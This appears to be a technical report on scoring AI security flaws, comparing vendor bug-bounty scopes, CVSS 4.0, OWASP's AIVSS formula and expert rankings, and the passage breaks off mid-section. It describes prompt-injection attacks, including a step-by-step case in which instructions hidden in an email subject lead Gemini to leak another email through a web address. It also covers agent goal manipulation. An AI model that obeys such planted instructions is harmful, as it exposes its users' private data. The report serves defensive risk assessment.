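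The 50% threshold measures likelihood, not severity. Bryan and colleagues' email attack would have fallen below it before the change to the assistant's instructions and met it afterwards, although each theft did the same harm.

A low success rate offers little protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each email has an independent 10% chance of working, an attacker who sends seven has a 52% chance of at least one success. The threshold makes more sense as a way to keep OpenAI's staff from investigating attacks they cannot reproduce.

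The number of tests also matters, and the announcement does not specify one. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of working at least five times in ten tests, so a researcher who ran only ten could easily misjudge whether it meets the threshold.

The theft finding, which has an 80% success rate, is in scope. The advice finding is less clearly in scope. OpenAI might accept it as some other harmful action, but the researcher would have to show that users could lose a substantial amount by following the advice.

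### What other vendors accept

Most AI companies say much less about such flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that, of 264 AI vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. The policies that mentioned AI flaws were most consistent about harms that also exist in ordinary software.

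| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, and they describe what companies wrote in their policies, not how they handled reports. No row covers influence over a person's decision. The closest is harmful output, which one vendor, the travel company Priceline, defined to include misleading responses.

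The most common reason for excluding a flaw, given by eight vendors, was that it had no demonstrable impact. Seven described the behaviour as expected, five said it could not be reproduced consistently, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. Only the lack of demonstrable impact and the low risk concern the amount of harm, so an exclusion is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

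Rewards for AI flaws followed no common pattern. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for traditional software flaws, nine generally paid more, and four paid less. No programme's highest reward for an AI flaw exceeded its highest reward for a traditional one.

### A scale with separate kinds of harm

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, rated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Most of the attacks hid instructions in an email subject or the title of a calendar invitation. In one, the process went as follows:

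1. The attacker sends an email with instructions in its subject line.
2. The user asks Gemini about recent emails, and Gemini reads the instructions.
3. Gemini writes a web address that contains the subject of another email.
4. The user types "thanks", which the instructions have defined as a trigger.
5. Gemini opens the address in the phone's browser, and the attacker's server records the subject.

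The researchers rated each attack's impact on money, daily operations, safety and privacy separately, using five levels from negligible to critical. The highest of the four ratings became the overall impact. Financial losses above $10,000, threats to life, the loss of an account, and the theft of emails or passwords all counted as critical.

For likelihood, they scored six factors from 0 to 3 and took the average. Email theft needed standard equipment (3), a proficient attacker (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a common user request (2):

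likelihood = (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Values of 2.4 or higher count as "very likely". A table then combines impact and likelihood into a risk level. The two attacks closest to the theft and advice findings received very different ratings.

| Rating | Email theft | Planted investment tip |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Negligible | Negligible |
| Operational | Negligible | Negligible |
| Safety | Negligible | Minor |
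| Privacy | Critical | Negligible |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Very likely |
| Risk | Critical | Medium |

Across the 14 attacks, Nassi and colleagues rated four risks as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. They report that 73% were high or worse, although ten of 14 is 71%. The critical attacks were email theft, a self-spreading version of it, live video of the user through Zoom, and opening the windows of the user's home. Planted disinformation was the only low risk, based on the summary table, which lists its safety impact as negligible. The paper's text lists that impact as minor, which would make the risk medium.

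The investment tip deserves a higher rating than it got. In the demonstration, Gemini recommended putting money into a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and the researchers rated the financial impact as negligible. A phishing victim also has to make a bad decision, typing a password or card number into a fake website, but the researchers counted the resulting loss as impact. They accounted for the victim's part by lowering the likelihood from "very likely" to "likely".

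If an assessor applies the same reasoning to the advice finding and a typical user would lose $5,000, the financial impact is severe, and a likelihood of "likely" makes the risk high. The method therefore works for influence over decisions, as long as the assessor counts losses that result from a person's decisions.

Recording four separate ratings lets a reader see why an attack ranks where it does. Opening the windows was critical for privacy and severe for safety, while email theft was critical for privacy alone. Both attacks get the same final label, so a team should keep the four ratings next to it. The method still compares unlike harms, because its definitions put a loss of $10,001 on the same level as a threat to someone's life.

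Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk with defences in place, such as separating the agents' contexts and asking the user to confirm actions. No risk then exceeded medium. They assumed that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, advanced AI skills, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. This lowered the likelihood to 7/6 (about 1.17), just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would have raised email theft from medium to high.

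These are judgements about what an attacker would need, not results from attacks on the defended system. Google deployed its own defences after the researchers reported the attacks. Google states in the paper that internal tests, including reruns of the original prompts, confirmed that these defences worked, but it gives no success rates.

### The theft and advice findings under each scheme

| Scheme | Theft finding | Advice finding |
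|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Critical | No level; content-related issue |
| Google, flagship product | Up to $15,000 | Up to $5,000 as context manipulation |
| OpenAI | In scope | Possibly in scope, with evidence of material harm |
| Nassi and colleagues | Critical | Medium, or high with a $5,000 loss counted |

The schemes rate the theft consistently but differ on the advice. A company using only Microsoft's scale could not rank the advice finding against even a minor security flaw. Under Google's bounty payments, the advice finding would rank below data theft but level with model theft.

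### Whether influence belongs in scope

Companies have practical reasons to exclude altered output from a bounty. Anyone can get a chatbot to produce something odd, and often only the person who typed the prompt sees it. Paying for every example would attract more reports than staff could read. Google also argues, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, that a bounty is the wrong format for content problems because its main purpose is to encourage reports of security flaws and abuse.

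Influence is also harder to prove. A researcher can show that an email reached an outside server, but needs a trial with human participants to show that a recommendation changed what people bought. Even then, the company may have no single line of code to fix. Google prefers users to report bad content inside the product, where the report can identify the model and include the conversation and other details that engineers need.

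These are good reasons for not paying a bounty, but they don't show that the harm is small. A company can exclude altered output from its bounty and still give it a severity level internally. If it doesn't, a report of altered advice goes into a feedback queue with complaints about tone and factual mistakes, and nobody compares it with the security flaws that the same engineers have to fix. Without a bounty, outside researchers also have less reason to look for such attacks, so a company may receive few reports and conclude that the attacks are rare. Piao and colleagues found that most public incidents involving AI vendors concerned content safety, while the vendors' policies concentrated on technical flaws.

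Microsoft's own rule for poisoned models also undermines the argument that influence cannot have a severity level, because an assessor who can decide whether a poisoned model affects other people's decisions can ask the same question about a poisoned memory.

A workable rule would assign altered output a severity level when four conditions hold: (1) the attacker is someone other than the user; (2) the change appears repeatedly in tests with the attacker's text but not in the same tests without it; (3) the change lasts beyond one answer or reaches several people; and (4) the assessor can name the decision at stake and estimate the harm from a bad choice. The advice finding meets the first and third conditions, and running the same tests without the attacker's text would show whether it meets the second. For the fourth, the company would need to know how much its users typically invest and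 how much more the recommended fund charges. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot insult the person who typed it fails the first condition because the attacker is the user.

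## Calculating a numerical score: CVSS and its extension for agents

A team with 30 findings labelled Critical still has to decide which to fix first, and a numerical score seems to offer a finer ranking. The industry standard is CVSS, which Microsoft and the NVD used to rate EchoLeak. OWASP's AIVSS raises a CVSS score according to what the agent can do.

### The eleven metrics of CVSS 4.0

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit with more than 650 member organisations, maintains CVSS. The EchoLeak ratings used an older version. In version 4.0, from 2023, an assessor chooses a value for each of eleven metrics. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists five that describe how easy a flaw is to exploit:

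| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether the attacker has to get around defences | Low, High |
| Attack Requirements | Whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target | None, Present |
| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
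| User Interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None, Passive, Active |

The other six metrics describe impact. The assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as None, Low or High, first for the vulnerable system and then for subsequent systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* defines the vulnerable system as the one with the flaw and subsequent systems as any others that are harmed. If an attacker hijacks an email assistant and uses it to delete records from a payroll database, the assistant is the vulnerable system and the database is a subsequent system.

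A calculator turns the eleven values into a score. In version 3.1, each value stood for a number in a formula. Version 4.0 sorts the possible combinations of values into groups that experts have ranked by severity. The calculator looks up the group's score and adjusts it for the exact combination. NVD rates scores as Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

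Ease of exploitation can change the severity band even when the harm stays the same. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. In another, a compromised software library takes over the agent's host computer. OWASP chose the same CVSS values for both, except that the first attacker needs an ordinary user account and the second needs no account. The first scores 8.7 (High) and the second 9.3 (Critical).

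FIRST emphasises that CVSS measures severity, not risk (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*). But a CVSS score already includes ease of exploitation, which is part of likelihood, so a team that multiplies the score by its own estimate of likelihood counts ease of exploitation twice.

### Human safety and recovery

FIRST includes human safety among subsequent systems, so an assessor can record a danger to people as a High loss of integrity or availability in those systems. A crashed server also gets a High, so the base score, which comes from the eleven metrics alone, doesn't distinguish an injury from an outage.

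Version 4.0 covers safety in two other places. One is a supplemental metric called Safety, but according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, supplemental metrics do not affect the score. The other is the environmental metrics, which a company uses to adjust the base score to its own circumstances. SecurityWeek reports that FIRST added safety values to these metrics, so a company that fills them in can give a higher score to a flaw that endangers people. However, vendors and public databases usually publish only the base score.

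The base score also omits much of what determines how bad an agent's actions are. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists Recovery among the supplemental metrics, which don't affect the score, so a system that recovers by itself gets the same number as one that stays down. CVSS also has no metric for the number of victims. The theft of 300 psychiatric records and the theft of 40,000 passwords for a recipe site could both count as a High loss of confidentiality.

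### Low scores for planted instructions

CVSS scores for attacks on agents can be surprisingly low. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined skills, which are add-ons that give an agent instructions and code for a particular task. Under CVSS 4.0, data exposure scored 1.84 and supply-chain threats 2.30, both in the Low band. On a separate scale for agents, the same skills were rated "Suspicious" because their instructions could make an agent send data out or load a harmful component while it was working.

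The low scores probably come from rating a skill's text rather than what an agent does after reading it. EchoLeak was also a planted instruction, but it scored 7.5 or 9.3 because the assessors rated the data that Copilot could send out. An assessor who starts from the harm can therefore give an agent a high score without extending CVSS.

The score also depends on the method used. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating, an older method separate from AIVSS. The OWASP rating was higher in most cases and classed six threats as Critical, while CVSS classed none that high. The comparison can't show which ratings are right because the methods measure different things, and only OWASP's includes the attacker's motive.

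### The AIVSS formula

Huang (2026) announced the latest version of AIVSS, 0.8, on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. OWASP considers the same flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

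The assessor first works out a CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions, not actions | Natural language drives actions and plans |
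| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Decides from broad signals |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Some variation within strict limits | High variation, weak limits |
| Opacity | Fully traceable decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited switching | Can take on roles or cross between customers' accounts |
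| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination |
| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The factor sum is the total of the ten ratings. Two formulas then give the result, which the assessor rounds to one decimal place:

uplift = (10 - CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

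score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default high, at 0.97, because attacks written in plain language are easy to reuse and attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack.

The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS.

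OWASP illustrates the calculation with a goal-manipulation example. An attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant through conversation, and the assistant starts giving inaccurate answers without setting off any alarms.

1. The assessor rates the attack as complex and the loss of confidentiality and integrity as Low. The CVSS score is 2.1.
2. Language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification each get 1. Autonomy gets 0.5 and the other three factors get 0. The factor sum is 6.5.
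3. The uplift is (10 - 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
4. With no mitigation, the score is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1.

The uplift moves the finding from Low to High and accounts for most of its score. The calculation does not depend on the subject of the inaccurate answers, so the result would be 7.1 whether the assistant recommended the wrong restaurant or a pension that cost each customer thousands of dollars.

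The CVSS part of this example also seems wrong. OWASP set User Interaction to Active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant. But FIRST's definition for version 3.1, quoted by Wunder and colleagues, counts only people other than the attacker, and Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* describes active interaction in version 4.0 as something the targeted user does. If only the attacker talks to the assistant, the value should be None, and the base score would be higher than 2.1.

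### High factor sums push scores together

Some simple algebra shows what the formula does to a list of findings. Let k be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Without mitigation:

score = CVSS + (10 - CVSS) × k = CVSS × (1 - k) + 10k

The first term shrinks differences between CVSS scores by a factor of 1 - k. The second adds the same amount to the score of every finding with the same k. The table shows the results for two flaws, with the threat multiplier at 0.97.

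| Factor sum | CVSS 2.1 becomes | CVSS 8.7 becomes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| 6.5 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.8 | 0.8 |

At a factor sum of 9, every finding with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more is Critical, so the scores largely reflect the agent and are of very little help in deciding which of its flaws to fix first.

The formula even gives a high score to a weakness that does no damage. Wunder and colleagues point out that CVSS severity should be None for such a weakness, for example when a web server reveals its version number. With a CVSS score of 0 and a factor sum of 9, the AIVSS score is 8.7, near the top of the High band. A team can avoid this by leaving findings without impact out of AIVSS.

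This also affects OWASP's advice on repairs. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent and warns that patching the flaw alone will not lower the AIVSS score much. In the goal-manipulation example, reducing the CVSS score from 2.1 to 0 would lower the AIVSS score only from 7.1 to 6.3. But a patch that fully removes a flaw leaves no finding to score. The advice makes more sense for prompt injection. Developers can rarely remove it completely, so limiting the agent's tools and autonomy may be the best available repair.

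All ten of OWASP's published examples have factor sums of at least 6.5, and all assume no effective mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.5 | 10.0 (Critical) |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Supply chain | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.5 | 9.7 (Critical) |
| Access control violation | 8.7 (High) | 8.0 | 9.7 (Critical) |
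| Cascading failures | 7.1 (High) | 8.0 | 9.4 (Critical) |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 (High) | 7.5 | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) |
| Untraceability | 5.3 (Medium) | 6.5 | 8.3 (High) |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 (Low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |

Under CVSS, three examples are Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three High. The range of scores narrows from 7.3 points to 2.9.

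OWASP writes that the uplift can significantly reshuffle the order of findings, and tells teams to follow the AIVSS order instead of the CVSS order. In its examples, the only change apart from ties is that cascading failures overtake identity impersonation. Larger changes would need agents with very different factor sums. A company with one simple chatbot and one powerful coding agent might see them, but a company ranking 20 flaws in the same coding agent probably would not.

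### What the ten factors add

The same flaw can do more harm in a more capable agent, as OWASP says, but CVSS 4.0 scores can already reflect much of that extra harm. OWASP tells assessors to rate the impact on subsequent systems according to everything the agent can reach through its tools and connections to other agents. In the tool-misuse example, the agent's access to internal development systems raises the CVSS score. The same access then receives the maximum scores for tools and multi-agent interaction, so the assessor counts it twice.

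The ten factors also carry equal weight, so an agent that takes instructions in natural language gets the same extra point as one that can operate a city's pumps. Yet powerful tools increase the harm an attacker can do, while non-determinism mainly affects how often an attack works and opacity affects how soon anyone notices.

OWASP's instructions leave it unclear whether assessors should rate the agent or the attack. The rubric describes the agent's characteristics, but the examples often rate an ability 0 when the attack didn't use it. In the goal-manipulation example, tools get 0 because external access isn't relevant to the scenario. If the assistant had broad tools and the assessor rated the whole agent, the factor sum would rise to 7.5 and the score to 7.8.

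Rating the attack makes more sense when a team compares findings within one agent. If the team rated the agent instead, every finding would have the same factor sum, and the uplift could not change the order of findings with the same threat multiplier.

### Exploit maturity and defences

The threat multiplier applies only to the uplift, so it has a large effect on findings with low CVSS scores and almost none on those with high ones. If both attacks were purely theoretical, the goal-manipulation score would fall from 7.1 to 4.7, but the tool-misuse score would fall only from 9.9 to 9.7.

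The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score and has a much larger effect. Since no score can exceed 10 before mitigation, strong defences cap every finding at 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium. Partial defences cap every finding at 8.3, which is High. A single judgement about the defences can therefore move a finding from Critical to Medium, however much harm the finding allows.

OWASP reserves the 0.67 for defences that have been validated and hold under real operating conditions. But the AIVSS template has no separate field for evidence of this, so readers of the record may be unable to tell whether anyone tested the defences. If a company requires extra review before release for every High or Critical finding, an assessor who wrongly rates the defences as strong exempts the finding from that review.

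The mitigation factor can also leave a score too high. OWASP set its lower limit at 0.67 because it believes no defence can eliminate the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It describes the value as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their defences work. Suppose a team blocks a data theft by removing the agent's only channel for sending information out. If the assessor changes only the mitigation factor, a score of 9.9 falls only to 6.6. The assessor should instead recalculate the CVSS score, because the attacker no longer gets any data.

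### A city's water supply and one executive

Two of the ten examples show how little the scores reflect the number of people harmed. In the critical-systems example, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to a water-treatment agent, which shuts down a city's water supply and starts an automated decontamination. In the impersonation example, an attacker uses a deepfake, a convincing AI-generated imitation of a person, to extort a company's chief executive. The extortion scores 9.3, slightly higher than the water shutdown at 9.2.

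The extortion and the shutdown both have a factor sum of 7.5, so their order depends entirely on their CVSS scores, 7.4 and 6.9 respectively. The extortion has a High impact on the vulnerable system's confidentiality and integrity, while the shutdown has a High impact on its integrity and availability. CVSS 4.0 puts the extortion's combination in a more severe group. No metric reflects the fact that the extortion affects a single executive and the shutdown a whole city.

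OWASP also rated the shutdown's impact on subsequent systems as None. That rating is hard to defend, since people without water are outside the agent and FIRST explicitly includes human safety among subsequent systems. A High rating would have raised the CVSS score. With equal factor sums, any CVSS score above 7.4 would have put the shutdown ahead before rounding, though the rounded scores could still have tied.

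The extortion example has a different problem. OWASP rated the autonomy, tools and opacity of the attacker's own deepfake system, not those of a compromised agent. The factor sum therefore describes how capable the attacker's system is, while in the water example it describes the victim's.

OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. By that rule, the shutdown and the extortion are both Critical, and the 0.1 difference between their scores should be ignored. OWASP also warns against averaging scores, because equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in harm.

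The reply is fair, and following the rule prevents some bad decisions, but it gives up the finer ranking that made a numerical score attractive. A team that follows the rule has four labels, and seven of OWASP's ten examples share the top one, so the team still needs another way to decide whether the water supply comes before the executive.

### Half a point and an older formula

According to OWASP, a difference between scores is still meaningful when it crosses a band boundary, as with 6.8 (Medium) and 7.2 (High). But a small change in one rating can move a score across a boundary. In the goal-manipulation example, OWASP gave self-modification the full point because the agent changes its own goal. The rubric reserves the full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, so 0.5 seems closer to the definition. That rating would lower the score to 6.7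 and the band to Medium.

The memory-manipulation example is just as close to a boundary. Scoring the tools factor half a point higher would raise the result from 8.9 (High) to 9.1 (Critical). An assessor should therefore recalculate a score with each doubtful factor half a point higher and half a point lower, and record both bands if the band changes.

The version of AIVSS can matter even more. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) used version 0.5 to score 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. That version averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier and the mitigation factor. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one arrangement of the agents.

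Applying the new formula to the published inputs gives much higher scores. The conversion is approximate because one of the ten factors changed from goal-driven planning in version 0.5 to natural language in version 0.8.

| Threat | CVSS | Factor sum | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text changes a purchase before the user or agent authorises it | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (High) | 9.4 (Critical) |
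| An attacker reuses a payment authorisation, one shopping agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| An attacker reuses a payment authorisation, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (Medium) | 9.4 (Critical) |

Version 0.8 of the formula improves on version 0.5 in that the uplift is never negative. Under version 0.5, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 could drop to 6.3 because the agent had few of the listed abilities, although having few abilities doesn't make an ordinary software flaw less harmful. But version 0.5 spread the scores of different findings further apart. Because the formula has changed between versions, a reader can't tell what "AIVSS 6.7" means without a version number.

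### How consistently people assign scores

All these calculations start from a person's choices. Wunder and colleagues tested how consistent those choices are by surveying 196 people who used CVSS at work. Each participant used version 3.1 to score four flaws from a set of eight. The survey focused on three metrics that experienced assessors had described as difficult: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which recorded whether harm spread beyond the flawed component. Because of this focus, the results show where assessors are likely to disagree but not how much they disagree about an average flaw.

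Two of the flaws involved a victim opening a harmful PDF, one in Google Chrome and the other in Adobe Acrobat.

| Flaw | Participants who chose Network | Participants who chose Local | FIRST's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | About 70% | About 30% | Network |
| Acrobat | About 40% | About 60% | Local |

Both sides had reasonable arguments. One participant noted that the PDF opened in Acrobat comes from the network, while another argued that the Acrobat flaw has no direct connection to the network software. FIRST's guidance treats Acrobat and Chrome differently because Acrobat opens local documents, while Chrome can also load a file directly from the network.

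Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again with no new information, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings from the first time. Disagreement had more to do with the metrics than with the assessors' experience or knowledge of the documentation, so training alone may not solve the problem. 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful.

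Older research had similar results. Wunder and colleagues cite Holm and Afridi's 2015 study of CVSS version 2, in which 38% of evaluations assigned a different severity than the NVD did.

Version 4.0 replaced Scope with the separate ratings for subsequent systems, which may help. Attack Vector remains, and agents make it harder to judge. If a coding agent on a laptop reads hidden instructions in a PDF that arrived by email, an assessor could choose Network because of how the file arrived, or Local because of where the agent opened it.

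User Interaction is also easy to misjudge for agents. Microsoft and the NVD both scored it as None for EchoLeak, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question before anything happened. Tenable describes Passive interaction in version 4.0 as something a user does without a conscious decision, such as a routine login. Asking an assistant an ordinary question seems closer to Passive than to None. A team that enters None for every zero-click attack will score some of them too high.

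The AIVSS formula shrinks all differences between CVSS scores, so disagreements about CVSS have less effect on the final score. At a factor sum of 6.5 and the default multipliers, two assessors who disagree by 2 points on the CVSS score end up about 0.7 apart on AIVSS. But they can also disagree about the ten factors. If they differ by half a point on three of them, in the same direction, their AIVSS scores for a finding with a CVSS score of 2.1 differ by more than 1 point.

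Wunder and colleagues' study offers no evidence on how consistently people rate those factors, so a company that adopts AIVSS should test this itself. Two people can score the same ten findings independently. They should compare their individual ratings as well as their totals, since different ratings can produce the same total. If they disagree about the band, the record should show both scores and the ratings that caused the difference.

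## Checking a ranking against expert votes, incident records and attack tests

Two assessors can agree on a score and both be wrong, so a team can also check its ranking against outside evidence such as expert votes on what is worst, records of past incidents, and the results of attack tests. These sources often conflict because they measure different things.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it misleads |
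|---|---|---|
| Expert votes | How worried practitioners are | Voters may picture different cases under the same name |
| Incident records | Failures that somebody noticed, reported and classified | Hidden failures are missing, and small ones count as much as large ones |
| Attack tests | How often particular attacks work on a particular system | Results depend on the testers' effort and on the goals they give the attacker |

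### Four orders from one organisation

OWASP has ranked largely the same agent risks several times, with different results. Agent Goal Hijack is first in its Agentic Top 10. The closest match among the AIVSS core risks, goal manipulation, is tenth in a list that OWASP says experts ordered from most to least severe. But AIVSS contributors placed goal manipulation near the top when OWASP surveyed them in December 2025.

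| AIVSS core risk | Place in AIVSS list | Contributor survey | AIVSS score of OWASP's example | Main match in Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1 | Upper middle | 9.9 | 2 and 5 |
| Access control violation | 2 | First | 9.7 | 3 and 10 |
| Cascading failures | 3 | Lower | 9.4 | 8 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 4 | Upper middle | 10.0 | 7 |
| Identity impersonation | 5 | Middle | 9.3 | 9 |
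| Memory manipulation | 6 | Upper middle | 8.9 | 6 |
| Critical systems interaction | 7 | Near the top | 9.2 | None |
| Supply chain | 8 | Middle | 9.7 | 4 |
| Untraceability | 9 | Lower | 8.3 | None |
| Goal manipulation | 10 | Near the top | 7.1 | 1 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The AIVSS list has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the example scores. The list and the survey both supposedly reflect expert opinion on severity, but their correlation is only about 0.1 if risks in the same survey tier count as tied.

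The gap for goal manipulation probably exists because people had different cases in mind. OWASP's scored example is the assistant that drifts into giving inaccurate answers. OWASP says the contributors were thinking of manipulated agents that cause irreversible effects in live infrastructure, financial systems or safety controls. Both judgements can be right, because goal manipulation includes both minor and severe cases.

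Cascading failures fell from third in the list to near the bottom of the survey. OWASP suggests that contributors saw them as a downstream problem that becomes severe only after something else has failed. Voters ranking by total damage instead of root cause could reasonably put them first, so a survey needs to specify which criterion to use.

The survey also separates the risks only weakly. The average scores spanned 31% of the possible range. On a scale from 1 to 10, that would be 2.8 points across ten risks, or about 0.3 points between neighbours. OWASP interprets the narrow spread as a sign that agent risks are closely connected. There are at least two other explanations:

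- Contributors may have disagreed so much that their answers cancelled out. If half of them rank a risk first and half rank it tenth, its average is 5.5, the same as if they had split between fifth and sixth.
- Each contributor may have rated nearly every risk as severe.

The individual answers would show which explanation is correct. OWASP's written findings include neither those answers nor the number of respondents, so a team shouldn't use small differences in the survey to choose between two repairs. The respondents had also helped develop AIVSS, so the survey is a weak outside check on it. OWASP treats the results as one data point and does not use them to change the scoring method.

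### What the numbers in the Agentic Top 10 mean

There is little evidence that the order of the Agentic Top 10 reflects severity, although the list looks like a ranking. OWASP calls the entries the "most critical" risks to agents, which explains why they were included but doesn't explain their order. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of the project, describes the project's aims as focusing attention on ten risks and combining real incidents with expert views. The slides don't give a rule for the order either.

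The examples in the slides also show why the numbers are safer to use as labels than as severity ratings. The impact is stolen data in the examples for Agent Goal Hijack (1), Tool Misuse (2) and Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (4). A team that read the numbers as severity would rank the same theft first, second or fourth, depending on how the attacker got in. It would also rate deceiving a person into approving a payment as mild, because Human-Agent Trust Exploitation is number 9.

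### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

OWASP has an older list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, for software that uses a large language model (LLM) as a component. The August 2026 edition was the first to use incident data as well as votes. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the method:

1. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI.
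2. Automated classifiers read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort.
3. The project gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

The project leaders gave the vote most of the weight so that one unusual year of incidents could not override it. They thought a quarter of the weight was enough for incidents to move an entry by a tier when votes and incidents differed widely.

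| Entry | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Votes compared with incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

Excessive agency means giving an application more functions, permissions or freedom than it needs. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls the difference for misinformation the widest on the list.

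The 75/25 split doesn't fully explain the final order. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection would have been first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If sensitive information disclosure was second in both, its average rank would be 2, which would have put it first. OWASP must therefore have used something other than plain ranks, such as the size of each entry's lead in the vote, or adjusted the result. How votes and incident counts are put on a common scale can matter as much as the weights.

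A lower rank also doesn't mean that a risk has decreased. Improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it) fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP broadened the entry. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says it fell because the entries above it became more urgent.

### Whether good defences explain the missing injections

OWASP argues that prompt injection deserves first place despite the low number of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

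Invicti goes further than the evidence allows when it treats the low count as proof that defences are working. Good defences are a plausible explanation, but the count would also be low if few attackers bothered with this threat, perhaps because stolen passwords are easier to use. People would also have taken a high count as support for ranking the threat first.

If the defence effect is real, companies' logs should contain many blocked injections, and poorly defended systems should suffer successful injections more often than well-defended ones. Companies could check both predictions, but a public database of incidents contains little evidence on either. Microsoft found that indirect injection was still its testers' most reliable way in. This shows that many defences fail against skilled attackers, which weakens the case that defences explain most of the gap.

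### Reporting bias

Reporting bias occurs when some kinds of failure are more likely than others to end up in the records. For each kind:

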